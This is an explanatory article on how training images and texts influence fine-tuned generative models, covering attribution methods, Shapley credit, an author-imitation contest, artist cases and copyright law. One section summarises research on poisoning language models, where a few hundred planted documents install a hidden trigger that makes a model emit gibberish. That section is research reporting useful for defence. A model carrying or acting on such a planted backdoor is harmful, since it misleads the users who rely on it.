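All the reference models for the 60 styles also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a model fine-tuned without the Cubism pictures may still have learned about cubism from the web pictures used in pretraining. The experiment therefore measured what 400 fine-tuning pictures added to a model that had already learned a lot about art, rather than what the model would be like if it had never trained on anything cubist.

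In October 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, tested whether removing a style does more than shrink the training set. They used LoRA to adapt Stable Diffusion 1.4 to equal numbers of ukiyo-e prints and Post-Impressionist paintings. They then repeated the training without one of the styles, and again without an equally large random selection from both. For the removed style $c$ and the other style $o$, they calculated

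$$\Delta_c=(E_c^{\text{style}}-E_c^{\text{random}})-(E_o^{\text{style}}-E_o^{\text{random}})$$

where each $E$ is the average denoising error on pictures of the style in the subscript, after the kind of removal in the superscript. A positive result means that removing style $c$ harmed that style more than the other one, compared with random removal. The result was 0.00127 for ukiyo-e and 0.00146 for Post-Impressionism.

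Both are positive, so it mattered which images were removed, not only how many. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because part of $\Delta_c$ may come from the remaining style doing better than it did after random removal. With two equal styles, removing one leaves all the images of the other, while random removal leaves only half of them. This experiment, too, tested how the images used for fine-tuning influence a model that had already trained on art.

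### Separating style from subject

In a generated picture of a cat in a Baroque style, the cat and the style may be influenced by different training images. Most attribution methods give each training image a single score for the whole picture. Wang and colleagues showed that unlearning can trace parts of a picture separately, such as a stop sign and a motorcycle, but a style is not confined to one region.

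Zhang and colleagues show that a single score can easily miss one of the sources. They trained a small model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles. For these outputs, D-TRAK, an existing method, almost always ranked red training images highest, but at most about 1% of the images in its top ten were triangles.

The same problem appeared with art. Zhang and colleagues tested four earlier methods on pictures generated in one of five historical styles. Depending on the method, between 63% and 95% of the ten highest-ranked training images had the right style. When the prompt also asked for a cat or a dog, this fell to between 17% and 21%, about what guessing among five styles would give. Their own method compares the model's internal responses to two prompts that differ only in the style, and 89% of its top ten had the right style. The comparison used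 only 30 generated pictures, and it measures whether the training images have the right label, which does not prove that they influenced the output.

All the methods were worse at finding the cats and dogs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned these animals well in pretraining, so the fine-tuning pictures changed it little. An artist's pictures could likewise greatly affect the style of a model's output but hardly affect its subject, and a single score would not show the difference.

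### Shapley values

Removing one artist at a time understates the influence of artists who resemble each other. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, addresses this by considering every combination of contributors. If $F(S)$ is the value of a model trained on the works of the artists in $S$, the credit of artist $i$ among $n$ artists is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\big]$$

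This is the average gain from adding artist $i$, over all the orders in which the artists could join.

Suppose Ana and Ben paint harbours in a similar style, and Carla paints portraits. A model trained on only Ana's or only Ben's works scores 60 points on some measure of quality, and a model trained on both scores 70. Adding Carla's works always raises the score by 30, so a model trained on all three artists scores 100. The table shows how much each artist adds.

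| Order of joining | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Ben, Carla, Ana | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **35** | **35** | **30** |

Removing one artist at a time from the full set would credit Ana and Ben with 10 points each and Carla with 30, leaving half of the 100 points unassigned. Carla would look three times as important as either harbour painter, although the harbour works together contribute 70 points. The Shapley values add up to the full 100.

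They have other properties that people tend to consider fair. Contributors who add the same amount to every combination get equal credit, and a contributor who never adds anything gets none. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that the matching total is especially useful for payment because it translates directly into an amount for each contributor.

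Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a model for every combination of artists. Three artists have eight combinations, and twenty have more than a million. To reduce the work, Lin and colleagues first shrink the model by removing many of its weights. They then fine-tune the smaller model briefly on each combination in a sample and estimate the Shapley values from the results. They prove that with enough fine-tuning the expected error stays within a fixed bound, but the proof assumes a loss with a simple bowl shape, which neural networks do not have.

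One study used LoRA to adapt Stable Diffusion to Post-Impressionist artworks, then divided the credit for the aesthetic quality of the model's pictures among the contributors. Its method identified important contributors better than existing attribution methods did, both in this experiment and in two others that used small photographs and celebrity faces.

However, aesthetic quality is a property of the model's output as a whole. An artist can get a high value because their works make the generated pictures more attractive in general, even if no picture resembles theirs. An artist whose style the model imitates perfectly could still get little or no value if their works do not raise the aesthetic score. To credit imitation, $F$ would have to measure likeness of style, which has all the problems described earlier.

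### Paying artists by influence

Several of these papers mention paying artists as a possible use of attribution, and the payments would depend heavily on how unequal influence is. Image generators typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, according to Wang and colleagues. Suppose one cent of this goes to artists. If two billion training images shared it equally, an artist with 200 works would earn one dollar after a billion generated pictures. If the artist's works instead received 20% of the cent whenever a user typed the artist's name, as in one case of the toy model, the artist would earn a dollar after 500 such pictures.

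No existing method can supply reliable shares for such a scheme. Fast methods rank images, and converting their similarity scores into percentages requires choosing a temperature. That choice would largely determine whether the money went to a few artists or to millions. Fitting the temperature to known exemplars does not solve the problem, because they show how fine-tuning changed a model, not how influence is spread over the pretraining images.

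Paying artists based on the effect of removing their work would underpay those who can stand in for each other, such as Ana and Ben. Shapley values avoid this, but they give an original artist and a close imitator equal credit because the calculation doesn't include who painted first. In the example, Ben gets the same 35 points even if he learned by copying Ana.

Contributors could also exploit the calculation. If Ana registers the same harbour paintings again under another name, the copies add nothing to the model, but one of her two names is now more likely to join before Ben. Her two names together get 43.3 points, and Ben's credit falls to 26.7. A payment scheme would need a reliable record of who made each picture, which captions collected from the web do not provide.

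Whoever adapts a model to one artist knows which pictures they used, so they don't need an attribution method to identify the exemplars. It is harder to decide how to divide the credit between the exemplars and the pretraining images. Suppose the base model alone is worth 40 points to a user who wants that artist's style, the exemplars alone are worth nothing, and the adapted model is worth 100. The Shapley value gives 70 points to the pretraining images and 30 to the exemplars. With five exemplars and two billion pretraining images, each exemplar still gets about 170 million times as much as the average pretraining image. If the calculation instead starts from the base model, the exemplars get all 60 points gained by adaptation. The choice between 30 points and 60 depends on what the payment is meant to reward, which cannot be determined by measuring influence.

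## Language models tuned on one author's books

Writers face much the same problem as illustrators, because anyone can fine-tune a language model on one novelist's books and have it write new passages in that novelist's voice. The best evidence on how well this works comes from a contest in which models and trained writers imitated the same authors.

### The contest

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Virginia Woolf. The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at leading American universities. Three of these writers imitated each author, for $75 a passage and with no time limit. They received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the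 style, and a summary of a real passage by the author, and had to write that passage as the author might have, in up to 450 words.

In the first round, three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers, with no further training. For the second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the ebooks, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each one. The model then learned to produce each passage from its summary and the author's name. Because the summary describes the content, much as StyleDrop's captions describe the subject of a picture, the training concentrates on style. The researchers excluded the passages used in the contest from the training data.

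The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw a human passage beside a model's without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Share choosing the model | Fine-tuned model: odds ratio | Share choosing the model |
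|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and higher values favour the model. The ratios look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. They appear to divide the odds that readers choose the model's passage by the odds that they choose the human one, so if a share $p$ of readers choose the model, the ratio is

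$$\text{OR}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The approximate percentages in the table come from this formula. They are consistent with the counts in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same contest that decided each pair by majority vote. With prompting, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs for quality and 72.0% for style. After fine-tuning, they preferred the model's passage in 62.2% of pairs for quality and 81.1% for style.

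For the median author in the second round, fine-tuning raised the share of readers choosing the model by 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. The use of different authors in the two rounds therefore does not explain the reversal.

Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author. At the rate paid in the study, a writer would earn about $25,000 for a 100,000-word novel. This comparison understates the cost of using the model, because the $81 covers only raw text that someone would still have to plan, select and edit.

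### How much text an author supplies

An author's complete works provide far more examples than five pictures. The smallest set in the study was Tony Tulathimutte's two books, while Haruki Murakami's had 22. Assuming 65,000 words per book and 450 per passage, that is roughly 300 passages for Tulathimutte and 3,000 for Murakami.

Both sets are still a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o's corpus, but one collection used to train the open model OLMo 2 has 3.71 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Murakami's 22 books would be about one part in 2 million of that collection, and Tulathimutte's two about one part in 21 million. Five pictures are one part in 400 million of the captioned images used to train the first Stable Diffusion models.

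The book study and a typical image LoRA run differ less in the amount of training than in the number of examples. The researchers trained on one passage per step and went through most authors' books three times, but only once for Murakami and three others with many or long books. This took about 900 steps for Tulathimutte and 3,000 for Murakami, compared with about 1,000 for a typical LoRA run on five images. But the LoRA run uses each image about 200 times, while the language models were trained on each passage only once or three times. The book study therefore shows that a model can pick up a style from many different examples with little repetition, but not how few examples it needs.

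Chakrabarty and colleagues found no correlation between the size of an author's body of work and the improvement from fine-tuning. The title of The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors writing styles using just two books* overstates what the study supports. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers, names Tulathimutte as a clear case where the model still struggled with style. Dhillon suggests that the small amount of text and a style full of transgressive humour, internet slang and sharp changes of tone may explain this. With only one author, the study cannot separate the effects of these two factors. A better test would be to fine-tune on two, five and twenty books by the same author.

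### Objections and replies

In *a simple question about ai and art*, the writer Ben Mauk objects that people buy Han Kang's books, not single paragraphs, and that readers may reward clarity and simple rhetorical devices more in an isolated paragraph than in a long work. Mauk doubts that a model can sustain a plot, or even a consistent style, without a person guiding it. Dhillon partly agrees. In the interview, Dhillon expects the imitation of voice to carry over to longer texts, because voice shows up quickly, but calls coherence over a whole book the bigger challenge and says the team is studying it next. Mauk's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that a fine-tuned model can replace a novelist than against the claim that it can imitate a novelist's prose.

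A second objection is that the models beat talented writers early in their careers, not the authors being imitated. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* says creative-writing students preferred the imitations to the authors' own work, but neither paper made that comparison. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they left out the original passages because judges might have recognised them or found them online.

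The comparison was also uneven. The writers received 20 samples, while the fine-tuned model trained on everything the author had published, on average 583 times as much text as a prompt contained. The researchers had GPT-4o correct the fine-tuned model's grammar and awkward phrasing, and they regenerated any passage that omitted part of the summary. These steps could have raised the quality scores. The 4,320 judgements in the second round all concern only 30 model-written passages, one per author.

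#### Quality and likeness

Readers can prefer a passage without finding it faithful. One general reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. The separate question about style only partly addresses this, because readers choose which of two imitations is closer to the original, and the one they choose may still be far from it.

With prompting, the experts' judgments of style and quality were closely linked, with a correlation of 0.64. This may be because they disliked the models' general habits, such as clichés and over-explained emotions, whoever the author was. Fine-tuning removed most of these habits. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as written by AI, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The reversal in the experts' preference could come partly from the model losing its own habits rather than acquiring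 the author's style. Testing passages from a model fine-tuned on a different novelist would help separate the two effects. The experts' preference rose more for style than for quality, which suggests that the model learned something specific to each author.

Prompting alone was still a weak way to imitate ordinary people's writing in early 2026. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their consistent style. They measured similarity with a network trained to recognise authors, a rough counterpart of CSD. Most models' imitations were usually less similar to a reviewer's texts than those texts were to one another. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it copied sentences and phrases extensively from the sample, which can raise a likeness score,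 as it can with pictures. Gupta and Ishihara also found that the models were better at imitating reviewers whose sample texts were more consistent.

#### Copying

Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for copying and regenerated the few passages that repeated the author's wording, so direct copying does not explain the readers' preferences. Because of this check, the contest shows what a careful user can get from the model rather than what it produces unsupervised.

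GPT-4o had probably learned from many of these books before fine-tuning. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models fine-tuned only on Murakami's novels reproduced long passages from books by more than 30 other authors. Those passages must have come from pretraining. Fine-tuning on an author's works may likewise bring out what the model already knew about that author, as well as teach it something new.

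#### Replications

The companion paper uses the same contest and experts as the main study, so it is not an independent replication. It has 131 general readers. The November 2026 version of the main study has 516, and also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. The quiz supports the finding that many readers like AI prose, but it measured preference rather than fidelity to an author, and Mauk's objection to short passages also applies to it. The contest used models from 2024, so its results may understate what current models can do.

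### When the number of documents matters more than their share

A few hundred passages can change a model when they are all it trains on. It is less obvious that a few hundred documents can matter when they are scattered through an entire pretraining corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with documents planted to make a model misbehave. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

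The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Their effect was similar in both, although it should have been about a twentieth as large in the largest model if ordinary text simply diluted their influence.

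Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden some dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and 250 documents still worked about as well. In fine-tuning too, a hundredfold increase in ordinary examples made little difference.

This is strong evidence against using a document's share of the corpus to measure its influence. The planted documents determined what the model wrote after the trigger phrase but had almost no effect on its other output.

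A rare trigger phrase is a special case, however, because no other documents give it a different continuation. It corresponds to the artist with no imitators in the toy model of one artist's share. The triggered behaviour is also simple, and every planted document links it to the same phrase. A novelist's style involves many habits at once, and other writers share some of them.

The result looks different without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on planted comments that favoured one of two rival subjects. The shift in the models' answers grew with the share of planted text. At a given share, the shift was about the same in small and large models before they were trained as assistants, but the larger models kept less of it afterwards. Share may well matter here, since other documents presumably mention the same subjects.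 However, the experiment does not separate the effect of share from that of number, because for a model of a given size, a larger share also means more planted documents.

Even with a trigger, the effect of planted documents depends on more than their number. Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text weakened the effect, but they did not test whether it survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning needs a minimum number of planted examples. Adding ordinary data weakens the effect when the number is near that minimum, but matters much less when it is far above it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to planted data also changes during training.

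### What carries over to images

The imitation thresholds for image generators were also a few hundred examples, and they did not rise in proportion to the size of the collection either. The similar numbers are probably a coincidence, since documents and pictures are different units and gibberish is easier to learn than a style. But in both cases, unrelated training data seem to do little to weaken an association they do not contradict.

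By this reasoning, a little-known illustrator's unusual name is like the trigger phrase, while a much-imitated painter's name is more like the subject of the planted comments, where each document has less influence because there are many others. None of these studies tested the comparison on an image generator.

Recent image generators can imitate a style well from a single picture supplied with the prompt, but the language models of 2024 did not satisfy expert readers even when given 20 passages. This may be because a picture shows its line, colour and brushwork all at once, while a writer's habits emerge only over many pages. The difference may also come from who judged the results, since most tests of image generators did not ask trained artists to compare the imitations with other artists' attempts.

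GPT-4o had learned from a great deal of fiction before it was fine-tuned, so the contest in the book study cannot show how much of each author's voice came from that author's own books. The study did not include a language model trained without fiction and then fine-tuned on one novelist, which would be the text equivalent of the image generator trained almost entirely on photographs.

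## Cases outside the laboratory

Most people who adapt a model to an artist's work publish no measurements, so the evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from a few well-reported cases. These cases show that imitation happens and how little it costs, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens or how faithful the imitations are.

### Hollie Mengert

In autumn 2022, about two months after Stable Diffusion's release, an engineering student adapted the model to imitate the work of the Los Angeles illustrator Hollie Mengert and published the result without asking her. Andy Baio, a technologist and writer, interviewed both for *Invasive Diffusion* (2022).

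The student, Ogbogu Kalu, had not known Mengert's work. He was helping another Reddit user, who had tried to fine-tune a model on it with poor results. Kalu refined the set of training images and ran DreamBooth, which retrains the whole network, on 32 of her illustrations. Training took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics processor and cost less than two dollars. The two users got very different results from the same artist's pictures, perhaps because Kalu chose better images or used better settings.

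The process needed no special expertise. Baio followed a YouTube tutorial and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 photographs of himself in about 20 minutes, for roughly 40 cents. The base model could not draw him from his name, although many photographs of him are online. The fine-tuned model could draw him as a Viking or in stained glass. Google had withheld its DreamBooth code for fear of misuse, but an engineer at another company released a public version for Stable Diffusion 11 days after the announcement.

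Mengert thought the model could imitate only her brush textures and some of her colours and shapes, which she called "the most surface-level area of art". She takes pride in expressions, appealing design and relatable characters, and she did not see in the generated pictures the decisions she would have made. It frustrated her that the tool carried her name but did not, in her view, imitate her style. If Kalu had asked permission to use her pictures, she would have refused. She could not have given it for some of them, because they belong to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House.

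Others disagreed about the likeness. The most popular comment on Kalu's Reddit post said that thousands of people could now copy her style "almost exactly". Mengert had reason to stress the differences, and casual viewers may have missed them. Nobody ran a blind comparison, so the case doesn't show how good the imitation was. Mengert's verdict resembles that of the painter Alan Kenny, who found an adapted model's pictures weak in composition.

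Later accounts have made the imitation sound better than Mengert thought it was. *StyleProtect* (2025), a paper on protecting artists from fine-tuning, cites Baio's report for the claim that the pictures closely mimicked her style and were shared without attribution. Mengert denied that they closely mimicked her style. As for attribution, she was troubled most by having her name on the model.

Kalu believed that training such a model was legal and that nobody can copyright a style. He also used a version of the bytes-per-image argument, pointing out that more than 100 terabytes of pictures had gone into a four-gigabyte model. That argument applies to the pretraining images, not the 32 illustrations. Artists suing over Stable Diffusion have used the same arithmetic to support the opposite side. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who described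 100,000 gigabytes of images compressed into a two-gigabyte file that "can recreate any of those". Experiments on memorisation have found nothing close to that ability.

Kalu argued on Reddit that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on one living artist was functionally no different from using it as released. That may be defensible morally, since both uses depend on artists' work, but it is wrong about influence. In Mengert's case, a user picked out 32 pictures and trained the model to link her name to them. Kalu partly conceded the point when Baio pressed him, saying that this case "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

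After hearing Mengert's reaction, Kalu renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. He said he had used her name because he did not want to seem to be hiding her influence. The new name did not change what the model had learned, and its Hugging Face page still gives "holliemengert artstyle" as the phrase that produces her style. Two days later, Kalu released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

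### An illustrator who supplied her own work

The children's book illustrator Betina Gotzen-Beek willingly gave her pictures to a small project on whether illustrators could use adapted models in their own work. The team trained three LoRA add-ons. The first used 69 images and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its pictures were inconsistent and often didn't look much like hers. The second used 44 images, chosen to be more varied, and did much better. It also trained for 8,800 steps instead of 6,900, so the improvement may not come entirely from the choice of images. The third used the same 44 images to adapt SDXL. It took about 13 hours to train on a single graphics card and gave the best results.

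Many of the training images were details, usually of characters, cropped from larger illustrations, so they probably came from fewer than 44 separate works. Image counts in such reports can therefore overstate how much of an artist's work a user needed.

Gotzen-Beek said that the perspectives, facial expressions and body shapes were exactly as she would want them, and that the shadows fell where she would have put them. She rejected a picture of a cat in a living room because neither the interior nor the colours were like hers. The 44 training images mostly showed characters and included no similar scene. An artist's choice of colour depends partly on the subject, so these images give little information about how she would paint a room.

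She approved of the expressions, which Mengert had found lacking in her own case. The difference could come from the newer base model, from the team's practice of generating four pictures at a time and keeping the best, or from the artists' situations. An illustrator who is helping to test a tool may judge its output more kindly than one who finds her name on it without warning.

The project also found fused fingers, odd eyes and brushstrokes less precise than those in a real painting, but fixing these by hand was much less work than painting a whole illustration. This saves time for an illustrator who controls the add-on. It would save the same time for anyone else who has the pictures, which is why consent matters so much to artists even when the technique is identical.

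### Greg Rutkowski

Most users who imitated Greg Rutkowski in 2022 did so without fine-tuning. Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes in a classical manner for games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. In September 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that indexed more than ten million pictures made with Stable Diffusion (*This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it*). Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 or fewer. PC Gamer repeats Rutkowski's own claim of 400,000 prompts.

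These numbers measure how often people used Rutkowski's name in prompts, not whether the pictures looked like his. Even 93,000 is less than 1% of Lexica's collection. Some of the demand had little to do with the training data. An earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had offered his name as an example prompt, and people presumably kept using it.

Rutkowski's complaint did not depend on a close likeness either, since a poor imitation labelled with an artist's name can crowd out the artist's real work in search results as easily as a good one. When he searched online for one of his works, he found pictures that carried his name but were not by him, and he worried that his real work would disappear among them. Kelly McKernan, another plaintiff in the artists' lawsuit, alleges in the *First Amended Complaint* that the top search result for their name was a picture made with Midjourney.

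#### How many of his pictures the model had seen

The complaint says that Rutkowski's works are in LAION-5B and gives examples, but doesn't say how many there are. Baio and the programmer Simon Willison searched the captions of 12 million pictures used in the later stages of Stable Diffusion's training. Only 15 captions mentioned Rutkowski, while 9,268 mentioned the painter Thomas Kinkade.

If the proportion were the same throughout the collection, there would be about 750 such pictures among the 600 million used in those later stages, and about 2,900 in the full 2.3 billion. Both figures are probably too high, because the 12 million were the pictures that an automatic filter had rated most attractive, and polished fantasy paintings are likely to score well. But a search for his name misses any picture whose caption gives only his DeviantArt username, 88grzes. The real number could be above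 or below the threshold of roughly 200 images that Verma and colleagues estimated for modern artists.

Rutkowski's captions may have increased each picture's influence on the model. He wrote English descriptions for the works he put online, to help people who use screen readers. The descriptions also gave collectors of training data text that matched the pictures, which many images on the web lack. A few hundred well-labelled paintings could plausibly teach a model more about a name than a larger number with vague or wrong captions, though nobody has tested this for Rutkowski.

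#### The new text encoder

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, and users soon noticed that the prompt phrase "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer gave the look they expected. Many assumed that the company had removed artists from the training data. Mostaque denied this, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He attributed the change to the new text encoder. Stable Diffusion 2 had replaced OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are unknown, with OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION's collection. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote. Fortune (2022) reports that he gave The Verge a similar explanation.

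If he was right, Rutkowski's name had a strong effect in the earlier versions partly because of pictures outside the collection that people were searching. The same paintings could also have affected the new model's response to his name much less, without anyone removing them, because their influence depended on the component that connected the name to them.

However, Stability AI had also removed sexual images from the training data, so the effect of the change can't be isolated. Mostaque was the only source for the explanation, and he had an interest in reassuring users that nobody had censored the model. Verma and colleagues later found higher imitation thresholds for version 2.1. This fits his account but is confounded in the same way.

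Mostaque also told users they could bring missing styles back by fine-tuning, and in 2023 some did so for Rutkowski with a LoRA add-on. The developers' choice of encoder had made his name less effective in prompts for everyone who used the new base model, but a single user with some of his pictures could still restore the style and share the file.

### Model-sharing sites

According to Baio, Hugging Face's library of user-made concepts held more than 700 models by November 2022. The largest count since then is in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), which covers everything published on Civitai up to January 2025. Of the 231,252 models it lists, only 9,948 could generate pictures on their own. The rest were add-ons such as LoRA files and textual-inversion vectors.

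About 15% of the add-ons (33,804) imitated a real person's appearance. Wagner and Cetinic could count these because Civitai labels them. The site's data have no similar label for add-ons that imitate an artist's style, and there seems to be no reliable count of those, or of how many name a living artist. The 15% figure shows that making an add-on for one identifiable individual had become routine, but it does not directly measure how often add-ons imitate artists' styles.

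The most popular add-ons mostly did not imitate a single artist, and none of the 30 with the most downloads had a title that seemed to name one. Several produced a general look, such as Chinese ink painting, anime line art or 3D rendering. Others corrected badly drawn hands or added detail, and many were pornographic. If there are many add-ons for individual illustrators, they must be further down the list. Their lower download counts would be little comfort to an illustrator, since one user with one file can produce any number of pictures.

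More than half of those 30 add-ons were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022. Download totals favour older files, which have had more time to collect downloads. Still, the experiments on early versions of Stable Diffusion tested models that many people kept using for years.

Prompts give another rough measure of imitation. *Civiverse* (2024) examined prompts that users had shared on Civitai between September 2023 and April 2024. Even popular artists' names each appeared in well under 1% of them; Carne Griffiths's name, for example, appeared in 0.38%. But a prompt that uses a style add-on need not contain the artist's name, so counting names can miss imitation that relies on fine-tuning.

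In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements In the Era Of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built an automatic test of whether an artist has a recognisable style and whether that style appears in generated pictures. Using simple prompts and three popular generators, they found that 20% of 372 prolific artists were at risk of having their style copied. The test measures what the models could do, so it doesn't show how often users copied these styles. It also leaves out fine-tuning, which matters most for artists who are not prolific.

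Outsiders usually cannot check what went into an add-on because, as Wagner and Cetinic note, users mostly keep their training sets to themselves. Kalu's 32 illustrations are known because he told a journalist about them, but most makers never give an interview, and a user who trains an add-on at home and keeps it leaves no public record. The cases that reach the press are also likely to involve models that worked well or angered someone.

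#### The sites' rules

The sites' rules have dealt more with people's faces than with artists' styles. Hugging Face's content policy of August 2023, which *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reproduces, restricted content published without the explicit consent of "the people represented". This wording protects people who appear in a picture. An illustrator in Mengert's position would have had to rely on a more general ban on content that violates a third party's rights, and show that the model violated such a right.

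In 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Wagner and Cetinic report that the site said it imposed the ban mainly to comply with regulations. As they describe it, the ban covers a person's likeness but not an artist's style. They also cite earlier research that found model-sharing sites slow to respond to artists' concerns about consent.

Add-ons are hard to withdraw once people have them. After the ban, about 5,000 of the affected models reappeared on Hugging Face, and nobody can delete the copies users had already downloaded. A ban on style add-ons would face the same difficulty, and moderators would also have to decide how closely an add-on must imitate an artist's style to be banned.

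### Small contributions in law

Whether the law protects a style is a separate question from how much an artist's pictures influenced a model. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) notes that copyright has not traditionally treated a work as infringing merely because it follows another's style, provided that it does not take significant expressive parts of the original. An adapted model could get a style entirely from 20 pictures by one illustrator and still produce new scenes that copy none of them. Kalu may therefore be legally right that nobody can copyright a style, but that does not reduce Mengert's influence on his model.

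In the lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, the artists suing also brought a claim against Midjourney under US trademark law. They allege that its product can imitate the "trade dress" of particular artists, meaning a distinctive look by which buyers recognise whose work they are seeing. Such a claim depends on what the public recognises, and the plaintiffs need not show what share of the training data their works made up.

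In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta over the use of their books to train its Llama language models. Meta made the most explicit argument that a single book contributes little, citing an expert's finding that adding one changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which Meta regarded as no more than noise. The finding may well be correct, but tests of general ability are the wrong way to measure one author's influence. A novelist's books could determine how a model responds to that novelist's name without changing its scores in mathematics or general knowledge.

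Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, mainly because the authors who sued had presented almost no evidence that Llama would harm the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence could often win, since a model trained on many books can flood the market with competing ones. This harm comes from all the books together, so it remains even when each one contributes little.

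The US Copyright Office reached a similar position in its report on generative AI training, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. The Office accepts that copyright does not protect style as such, but it thinks that when training lets a model imitate a creator's style, the damage to that creator's market can count against a fair use defence. The report does not bind the courts. Under this approach, an artist would need evidence of lost sales or commissions more than an estimate of how much their work influenced the model, although showing that the training made the imitation possible would help.

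Chinese courts have dealt with fine-tuning more directly. Users of an AI platform trained LoRA add-ons on pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and shared them so that others could generate the character. The Hangzhou Internet Court held in 2024 that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision that December, with damages of 30,000 yuan, or about $4,000. The case concerned a character, which copyright protects, so it does not establish that imitating a style is unlawful. Because each add-on was trained on pictures of a single character, the source of the likeness was clear without an attribution method, and the number of other images used to train the base model had little bearing on who was responsible.
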